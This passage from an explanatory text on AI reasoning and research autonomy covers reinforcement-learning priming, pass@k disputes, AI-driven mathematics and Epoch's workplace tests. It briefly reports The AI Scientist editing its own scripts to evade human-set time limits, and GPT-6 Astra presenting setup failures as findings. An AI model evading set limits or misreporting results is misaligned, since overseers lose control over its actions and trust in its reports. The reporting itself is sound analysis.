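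To find out whether the habits caused the difference in learning, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a small amount of extra training, which they called priming, before the reinforcement learning. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown solutions that showed particular habits. In one set of examples, every solution ended in a wrong answer. They also made two control sets, leaving the reasoning empty in one and filling it with placeholder tokens in the other. Separately, they trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages that were either rich in the four habits or nearly free of them.

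| Extra training before reinforcement learning | Llama's performance on Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Solutions showing the habits | As good as Qwen's or better |
| Solutions showing the habits, all with wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |
| Web pages rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen's |
| Web pages with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

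The examples with wrong answers are the most informative, because Llama can't have improved by memorizing correct solutions from them. It could still learn from them how to try one combination, reject it and try another. The placeholder results also rule out the possibility that Llama only needed to write longer answers. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a model needs some habits before this kind of training can work well.

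When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favor other habits. In Countdown, a player can reject a failed attempt at once by comparing it with the target, but few real problems can be checked so quickly.

The experiments with web pages link this result to the base model's training data. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent, probably because people usually publish solutions without their failed attempts. But a small amount of such text was enough to change how much Llama gained. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained the same Llama model on mathematics before reinforcement learning. Without the extra mathematics, its average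 across five benchmarks rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. With training on a large set of mathematical web pages and then on questions with solutions, the average reached 20.7%.

Models such as Qwen and DeepSeek-V3-Base therefore already backtracked before reinforcement learning, while backtracking became common in Llama only after researchers introduced it. But a model that already backtracks may still learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

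### Counting solutions over many attempts

A model that fails a problem once may succeed on a later attempt, because it chooses its tokens partly at random. Researchers allow for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

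| Number of attempts at each problem | Base model's average | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts, the base model solves both problems and the trained model solves only one. Training made the model more reliable on a problem the base model could already solve, but less likely to solve the other.

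Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six math benchmarks, they compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues reached the same conclusion from tests on programming and on questions about images.

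A model can reach a correct final answer without correct reasoning, especially over many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 questions they examined, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the much smaller AIME sample, the base model had done so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance.

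Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model could already have produced them. By contrast, distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's solutions, allowed the smaller model to solve additional problems. This suggests that the models could have learned more, and that training them only on their own attempts had limited them.

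For most users, the improvement on a single attempt matters most. A student can't tell which of 256 answers is correct, but a programmer with a good set of tests can, and might therefore do better with the base model. Yue and colleagues disputed that reinforcement learning had given these models fundamentally new ways to reason, not that it was useful. They suggested that longer or more interactive training might produce new ways to reason. Their main mathematics comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero has 671 billion.

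### Replies to the pass@k results

Researchers at NVIDIA replied in 2025 that most reinforcement learning runs were too short to show what the method could do. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved problems its base model had failed even over many attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, summarizes the argument on this side that a model can find and reinforce genuinely new solutions if given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. If so, the limit Yue and colleagues found applies to particular training runs rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

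A second reply concerns the measure itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that pass@256 is already close to its maximum for any problem the model sometimes solves. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. The training also narrows the range of solutions the model tries, so it can stop solving other problems that it previously solved only rarely. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even if the model has learned to solve some new problems.

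Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems. Over the last three-quarters of training, from the fifth pass on, its average accuracy on one attempt at two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solved to unsolved.

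A few of these gains could be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, so the problem could seem to have become solvable when nothing had changed. Chen and colleagues' other experiment is stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. When they trained it on problems it already solved more often, pass@256 fell, with larger drops for easier problems.

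This result is surprising because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a form of training in which a wrong answer earns −1, so a model can still learn by making its failed approaches less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the same difficulty keeps standard training within the base model's range, since problems just beyond that range provide no successful solutions to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, as a way past the base model's limits.

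Other researchers accept that a model needs some successes to learn from but argue that it can combine them into something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already perform, which lets it build long solutions that the base model lacked. In a 20-step solution, like the proof discussed earlier, raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 95% raises the success rate from about one in a million to 36%, because the gains at each step multiply. The full solution is therefore new in practice, although it contains no new steps.

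Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. In principle, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so it could produce any correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. By that reasonable standard, most of the improvement they studied was in reliability. But their results don't show what happens to problems that the base model solves once in a million attempts.

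The survey suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how hard a task is for the base model. Training mostly makes success more frequent on tasks the model can already do, and may produce new behavior on tasks near the edge of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn to combine skills from their earlier training, but says it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. Chen and colleagues found that training can make some new problems solvable even as the total number of solvable problems falls, so a fall in pass@k is not enough to show that a model has learned nothing new.

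### Whether visible backtracking helps a model reach the answer

A language model can't erase what it has written, so it backtracks by adding text that rejects an earlier step. It then predicts each new token from both the rejected attempt and the rejection. This could help in the same way that other written steps do in chain-of-thought prompting. A model might also write "wait" because the word is common in this kind of text, without changing its approach.

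According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 often signals that it is reconsidering with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". But *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1's training in which the model learned complex self-correction without the conversational "aha" phrases. Counting such phrases can therefore miss real backtracking, and it can also include false cases.

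Liu and colleagues tested whether answers containing self-reflection were more accurate. They took questions on which R1-Zero had shown self-reflection in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with self-reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. This weakens the assumption that more reflection means better reasoning, but it doesn't show that reflection is useless. Self-reflection may appear more often after R1-Zero has already made a mistake. Those attempts would be less likely to succeed anyway, which could hide a real benefit.

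Gandhi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the habits directly. Llama improved more after learning to backtrack, and extra tokens without any reasoning did not have the same effect. However, the researchers introduced the habits before reinforcement learning and measured the result afterwards, so backtracking may have helped mainly during training. By trying several combinations in one answer, the model could have found more correct solutions to reinforce.

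Early in the run, Qwen's outputs included comments on its attempts, such as that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later outputs mostly left out these comments and moved from one failed attempt to the next until one reached the target. This suggests that, at least in Countdown, trying alternatives was more important than announcing the change of approach.

A more direct test would remove or alter the point where a finished model backtracks, then let it continue from there. If accuracy fell more than after a similar change elsewhere in the response, the backtracking would be contributing to the model's accuracy. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues ran this test. Their results show that a tendency to backtrack can help a model learn, but not how often a particular "wait" changes the answer.

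## Demonstrations and work records: from assisted to autonomous research

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a program can check a model's answers during training. In research, nobody has the answer yet, and someone also has to decide which questions are worth asking. In 2026, AI companies reported that their models were doing much of this work autonomously. That word can describe very different divisions of labor, so it helps to ask four questions about each case:

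- Who chose the problem?
- Who guided the work?
- Who checked the result?
- Who wrote it up?

The finished paper often doesn't show how much a person contributed. A proof may look the same whether a mathematician suggested the main idea or only typed in the problem. To tell which happened, a reader needs the prompts or some other record of the work.

### Coscientist and The AI Scientist

The April 2023 preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* describes a system that Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes at Carnegie Mellon University built around OpenAI's GPT-4. One part of the system planned experiments, and other parts searched the web and technical documentation and ran code. The system could also carry out experiments in a cloud laboratory, where customers control automated equipment over the internet.

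The researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4 helped with the writing, but the researchers say they read, corrected and verified everything in the paper. "Autonomous" therefore referred mainly to planning and running the experiments, though Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the experiments, according to the preprint's list of contributions.

*Nature* published the work that December as *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), without the word "emergent" in the title. The paper named the system Coscientist and described six tasks. In one, Coscientist improved the conditions for palladium-catalyzed cross-couplings, reactions that chemists use to join carbon-based molecules. The new title fits the work better, because the researchers had designed Coscientist to do experiments. If anything was emergent, it was GPT-4's ability to turn a request into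 a workable plan.

A year later, researchers at the company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia introduced a system that went further on all four questions, in *The AI Scientist* (2024). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the system's language models proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the code to test them, plotted the results and produced a full paper with a literature review. An automated reviewer then assessed the paper. People built this pipeline and set a time limit for each experiment run, but they didn't have to intervene between the idea and the review. The system sometimes edited its own scripts to get around those time limits.

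The system carried out every step of the research, but often poorly. Joeran Beel and two colleagues tested it in 2025 and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. It also presented well-known ideas as new. Sakana's researchers then built a second version and submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where human reviewers gave one of them scores high enough for acceptance. So a less autonomous system may contribute to more important research than an almost fully autonomous one, which can still produce mostly weak work.

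### The unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, made in 1946. The problem is to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős knew how to do a little better by choosing the spacing of the grid carefully, and he believed that no arrangement could do much better than that. If f(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, his conjecture was that for every ε > 0, however small,

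f(n) = O(n^(1+ε))

This means that f(n) never exceeds some constant multiple of n^(1+ε). Mathematicians proved the bound with an exponent of 4/3 in 1984 and made little progress after that. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to show that for some fixed exponent above 1, the bound fails however large the constant. A single arrangement would not have been enough, because the conjecture concerns arbitrarily large numbers of points.

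People chose the problem, since Erdős had posed it and OpenAI gave it to the model. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians before announcing it and published their reactions. One of them, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Presumably he had found earlier ones interesting mainly for what they suggested about future models.

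Earlier demonstrations had involved more human help. OpenAI said in a collection of case studies that GPT-5, its leading model in 2025, could assist researchers "under expert oversight". Some of the examples were new results and others were rediscoveries. OpenAI warned that GPT-5 could produce plausible-looking but false proofs and might follow an unproductive line of reasoning unless someone corrected it, so an expert had to do much of the guiding and checking.

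### 372 problems out of about 4,000

In August, OpenAI followed the unit-distance result with ten more on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI said they included advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. On October 6 it released 722 papers on 372 open problems from nearly every broad area of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analyzed this release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

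OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model completely solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 230 problems, and proved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of all the problems it tried. Ninety of the 372 were on a list of 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems had ranked as the most important.

Some of the results were among the most important in their fields. One concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, unproved at the time, places them on its center line. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros from more than a sliver along each edge that narrows with height. The model proved that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the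 strip on either side. Another paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximate solutions than current methods give is intractable.

Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying a great many cases. A proof has to cover every case, so the model was doing more than a large automated search for exceptions.

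The release is easier to assess for autonomy than most because the procedure was uniform. People had posed the problems, and OpenAI picked which ones to try. For most of them, nobody guided the model after the first prompt. However, OpenAI published the prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. It also said the zeta-function result did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the model used far more computation on that result than the release's average, which was equivalent to about three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription for individuals.

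A program did much of the checking. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which may take much less work than reading the proof. The zeta-function paper has 199 pages, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library.

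Human readers had to check the other results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. These counts can't yet give an error rate, because experts had had only four days to read hundreds of papers.

The model's writing made their work harder. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the model's paper impossible to read without help from AI, because important claims were scattered through the text and citations were often irrelevant. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central part of the argument achieved, it pieced the answer together from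 different places in the paper. With a Lean proof, she could be sure that the conjecture was true but still not understand why.

In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a set of points, such as towns that need power, using a given list of possible links. For decades, researchers had wanted a method that made no random choices and whose running time grew only in proportion to the number of links. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves.

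| Case | Chose the problem | Guided the work | Checked the result | Wrote it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist (2023) | Researchers | GPT-4, with a researcher assisting | Researchers | Researchers, with help from GPT-4 |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | The system | The system | An automated reviewer | The system |
| OpenAI's October release (2026) | OpenAI | The model, usually after one prompt | Lean for 42%, people for the rest | The model |
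| Minimum spanning trees (2026) | Researchers | The model, with little help | Researchers | Researchers |

The table doesn't show a steady move from assisted to autonomous research. The AI Scientist had the most freedom in 2024 and produced the least valuable results. By 2026, people had left it to models to find the main idea, which used to need the most expertise, but they still chose the problems and often checked the answers. Because people had rewritten the argument, Khanna, Putterman and Song's readers could follow it more easily than Moshkovitz could follow the model's paper.

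### What published successes leave out

A single correct proof shows that a model can solve an important open problem, but not how often the model succeeds. After the unit-distance announcement, outsiders could not tell whether the model had solved the only problem OpenAI gave it or one of thousands. OpenAI acknowledged the same limit in its GPT-5 case studies, which it called "curated illustrations" and not a systematic sample.

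The October release is more informative because OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model had tried. It succeeded on 372 of about 4,000, or 9%, compared with the 45% OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. The earlier problems may have been much easier, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a decline. But the comparison shows how much a success rate depends on who picks the problems.

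The number of attempts at each problem also matters, as it did in the pass@k comparisons. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a company that makes 10,000 attempts and can recognize a correct proof will almost certainly get one, while someone who asks once almost certainly won't. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had used as many as 10,000 agents at once for earlier results, and that the low average cost in October rules out that many agents. The October results are therefore better evidence of what an ordinary user might be able to do with such a model.

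Looking only at successes also makes it easy to underestimate costs. Leech and colleagues put the computation for each October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much, the total cost per success was almost eleven times as high, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary, and it is a better guide to the cost of attempting another list of problems.

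Working out when the ability began is harder still. If a model can solve one in 5,000 of the problems on a very long list and its developer tries 40 of them, the chance of any success is less than 1%. If the developer tries 4,000, the chance of at least one success is about 55%. The date of the first success therefore depends partly on how many problems the developer tries, and the date the public learns of it depends on when the developer chooses to publish. To find when the ability began, someone would have to give the same problems to a series of older models, with the same prompts and amount of computation.

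### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

Records of everyday work avoid some of these problems because they include failures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs, use other software and work for long periods. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

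By this definition, people still choose the problem. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to train larger systems or release them. The agents' token use fits that description. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall during the year, and one stopped holding them.

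To measure success, OpenAI had an AI system read the records of past sessions and judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. It also estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear, which would make the success rates too high if failures were harder to recognize than successes. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

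A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covered work that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimated time for a person | Completed without intervention, March | Completed without intervention, October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
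| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The rise in both rows makes it less likely that the doubling in the first row was a fluke. These results don't measure how much the agents speed up AI development as a whole, since research also depends on computing power and on steps that agents can't yet do.

OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability, because researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. Such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of the total, overall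 success would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents never improved.

Tasks within each time band could instead have become harder, in which case the agents improved by more than the table suggests. People tend to hand over harder work after easier work goes well, and OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from improvements in the agents by giving the October agents a fixed set of tasks saved from March.

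Greater use is even weaker evidence of greater ability. In October the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000 a day. OpenAI says that a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work could each account for part of the increase. Use may also rise because an agent needs several attempts.

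### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on the kind of work it expects of its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round of tests in October. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task, with no human help.

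In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch scored AI models' work against lists of requirements that it would apply to a person. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision, and an employee would have had to find and correct each mistake. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

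In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models without help, but it could not be trusted to check the result. It set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An attentive researcher would have noticed that so many missing answers probably pointed to a fault in the setup.

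Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general ability. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to check itself.

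Epoch's all-or-nothing pass mark works like exact match. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 82% of the time will meet all 20 only 2% of the time, so steady progress could stay hidden and then look sudden. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to go from fail to pass in this way as models improve.

Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and employees now partly automate that step. The removal makes the later score of zero look slightly worse than it should. OpenAI's announcements have the opposite bias, because they left out most of the failures.

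OpenAI's 46% and Epoch's zero are compatible. OpenAI's researchers decided what to delegate, and they had good reason to choose tasks that suited the agents. Much of that work also had a clear outcome, such as whether a program runs. Epoch selected tasks to represent its work, including many that call for judgment about what is interesting or clear. The models it tested did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), another Epoch study, also answers "No" based on early evidence.

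The same distinction helps explain how a model could prove the Unique Games Conjecture while others that autumn failed to produce a satisfactory short report. Mathematicians had already stated the conjecture precisely and agreed that it was important, and Lean could check the proof. Nobody has an equivalent of Lean for deciding whether an experiment is worth running. Where a task has neither a precise question nor a reliable check, people still do most of the work of choosing the problem and checking the result, the subjects of the first and third autonomy questions.

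### Autonomous research and the four claims

AI systems that could solve famous open problems were new in 2026, at least compared with models from a few years earlier. Leech and colleagues recall that in 2021 every AI system struggled with grade-school word problems. But AI systems could already do research in a looser sense. The AI Scientist was running experiments and writing papers in 2024, and OpenAI's agents were already completing 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026. Calling "autonomous research" a single new ability hides the fact that these abilities appeared at different times.

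It is much harder to argue that the models weren't trained to do research. By 2026, developers had been training models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code for at least two years, and had also trained them on the long tasks that agents do. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI had named an automated research intern as a goal. By contrast, nobody had selected training examples to teach GPT-2 to translate.

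Still, solving an open problem is good evidence against plain memorization, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. This removes much of the doubt about leaked test questions, though someone may have solved the problem earlier in a paper that the experts overlooked. The model may also rely heavily on published methods. Its zeta-function paper introduces a new technique but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Mathematicians often make progress this way too, and the example fits the view that reinforcement learning helps models combine steps they already know.

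OpenAI published one result in May, ten in August and 372 in October. These counts alone don't show that the models' ability rose abruptly, because OpenAI decided how many problems to try each time, how much computation to use and when to release the answers, and it did not use the same procedure throughout. The work records are better evidence of how ability changed, but they compare only March with October, so they can't show whether the improvement came gradually or in a jump with one new model. Dates alone also don't show whether the mathematics results began at a particular level of next-token error.

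OpenAI gave itself about a year to build a research intern and announced on time that it had succeeded. The target is some evidence that the ability didn't take its developers by surprise, but it isn't the same as an independent forecast, especially since the company also decides whether it has met the target. After an earlier trial in which AI failed at all of his own work tasks, Epoch's Anson Ho made the more cautious prediction that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

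The general trend is easier to predict than particular discoveries. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said no one had imagined proving the zeta-function result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. His surprise was about the mathematics, but it supports Boaz Barak's argument that we can't measure a model's progress toward a solution when we don't know the steps it requires. OpenAI could have tested that argument directly by asking experts, before the model began, which of the 4,000 problems it would solve.

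## How researchers, companies and the press have used the word

Researchers were already using "emergent" for several different things when Boiko and colleagues dropped it from the title of their Coscientist paper in 2023. Wei and colleagues had used it to compare models of different sizes, and Boiko and colleagues had used it for an agent built around one model. Others later used it for behaviors that a model developed during training. Each use needs a different comparison to support it.

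| Date | Words used | What they described | What would support them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "not present in smaller models" | The abilities that Wei and colleagues collected | Tests of smaller models trained in the same way |
| April 2023 | "Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities" | GPT-4 planning and running chemistry experiments | Tests of the same system with a weaker model in GPT-4's place |
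| 2025 | "spontaneous emergence" | Long chains of thought and self-reflection in *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Tests of the same model before and during training |

If a model begins to backtrack during reinforcement learning, for example, that doesn't show that smaller models can't.

### Five meanings and a poll

Anna Rogers, who studies language models at the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected five definitions of "emergence" and objects to all of them. *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties* (Rogers, 2023) gave four, which also appear in her paper with Luccioni. *Facts on LLMs* (Rogers, 2025) added "emergence during training".

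| What "emergent" means | Objection |
|---|---|
| The model was not explicitly trained for it | Nobody can show this without analyzing the training data |
| The model learned it from its training data | "Learned" would do |
| Larger models have it and smaller ones don't | Larger models have more capacity to learn from training examples that resemble the test |
| It appears sharply and unpredictably as models grow | The scoring rule can produce the sharpness |
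| It appears during training | "Training dynamics" would do |

Some of these meanings conflict. If GPT-3 learned translation from passages on the web, that ability is emergent when the word means "learned from the training data" but not when it means "not taught by the training data".

*Facts on LLMs* reports Rogers's survey of 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Most took "emergence" to mean roughly the same as generalization, a model's success at things its training did not cover, and most did not believe in emergence. In July 2024, Rogers wrote that the most common meaning in her polls, properties "not backed by training data", was the one that makes the most headlines and has the least evidence.

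The two results are compatible, since someone who doubts that models generalize beyond their data can still accept that the largest GPT-3 model added numbers that smaller ones couldn't. The poll is better evidence of what researchers mean by the word than of how many reject the idea. Rogers polled at least one audience live, during a talk at a Copenhagen conference in November 2023 in which she argued that nobody had established emergent properties. If many of the 220 answers came from similar talks, the respondents may have been unusually skeptical. She published the poll in 2024, before AI systems had proved major open conjectures, and opinions may have changed since.

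Berti and colleagues surveyed roughly 100 papers, and according to Krakauer and colleagues, most of them equate emergence with an ability appearing discontinuously as data or model size increases. When such a paper shows a jump on a scaling curve, many readers may take it to have shown something different, that the model went beyond its training data.

Those readers may also take it as a sign of intelligence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields. Rogers, one of the team, reports that the criteria for intelligence they most agreed on were generalization, adaptability and reasoning. Few thought models met the standard. The number who called current models such as ChatGPT intelligent was between the number who said this of amoebas and the number who said it of ants.

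The rapid growth of language model research makes it hard to measure how much more common the word "emergent" has become. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) counted the papers at major language-processing conferences that mention at least one language model, and found 273 of 778 at a conference in 2020 and 877 of 1,047 at another in 2023. If a constant 5% of those papers had used "emergent", the number using it would have risen from about 14 to 44. A fair count would correct for this growth and exclude everyday uses, such as a problem that "emerged" during a project. It would also need a comparison with other fields, since *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2026) describes the term as increasingly common across the sciences.

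### Claims made without searching the training data

Rogers and Luccioni argue that people who call an ability untaught often mean only that its developers didn't know what was in the training data. By that definition, they write, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. Rogers asked in her 2023 slides whether companies that keep their training data secret can therefore "claim any emergent properties they like".

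Writing new test questions does not solve this problem. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-4 on questions they had written themselves and checked against public web pages. They concluded that it had a very advanced "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Rogers and Luccioni point out that at least two later studies concluded the opposite. Checking the public web isn't enough, because the training data may include other text. Rogers and Luccioni note that until spring 2023, OpenAI could by default train on what researchers sent to its models through its paid programming interface, including their hardest test questions.

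Training data may also explain why models of similar size have different abilities. Rogers's slides show part of Wei's list of 137 emergent abilities, which includes 15 for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and 8 others for LaMDA (137 billion), one of them involving Swahili and English proverbs. GPT-3 is the larger model, so if it failed the tasks on LaMDA's list, its size can't be the reason.

Rogers asked her audience what would have to be missing from GPT-3's training data before its ability to translate counted as emergent: word lists, translated word lists, parallel texts or all the French. Briakou and colleagues had run much of this test on smaller models that year, by removing translations and other foreign text in stages. Rogers and Luccioni therefore go a little too far when they say that researchers lacked even a methodology for such questions. But Briakou and colleagues' search missed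 translations of single words, so some of the word lists that Rogers asked about may have remained.

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that tests for emergent abilities often measure in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. According to Rogers's summary of their results, in-context learning accounts for nearly all the abilities they examined, and training on instructions mainly helps models use it better.

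This explanation replaces many puzzling abilities with one, in-context learning, which researchers still have to explain. Rogers cites experiments in which this ability developed only in transformers, and only when the training data had certain patterns, such as items that recur in clusters. That fits the finding that small models learned to copy only if their training text contained repetition. So the training data needed the right structure, even if it contained no examples of the final task.

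### What Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require

Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems, want to reserve "emergence" for its meaning in that field. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent only if it allows a shorter description of this kind that still predicts what the system will do. The property doesn't have to appear abruptly or surprise anyone.

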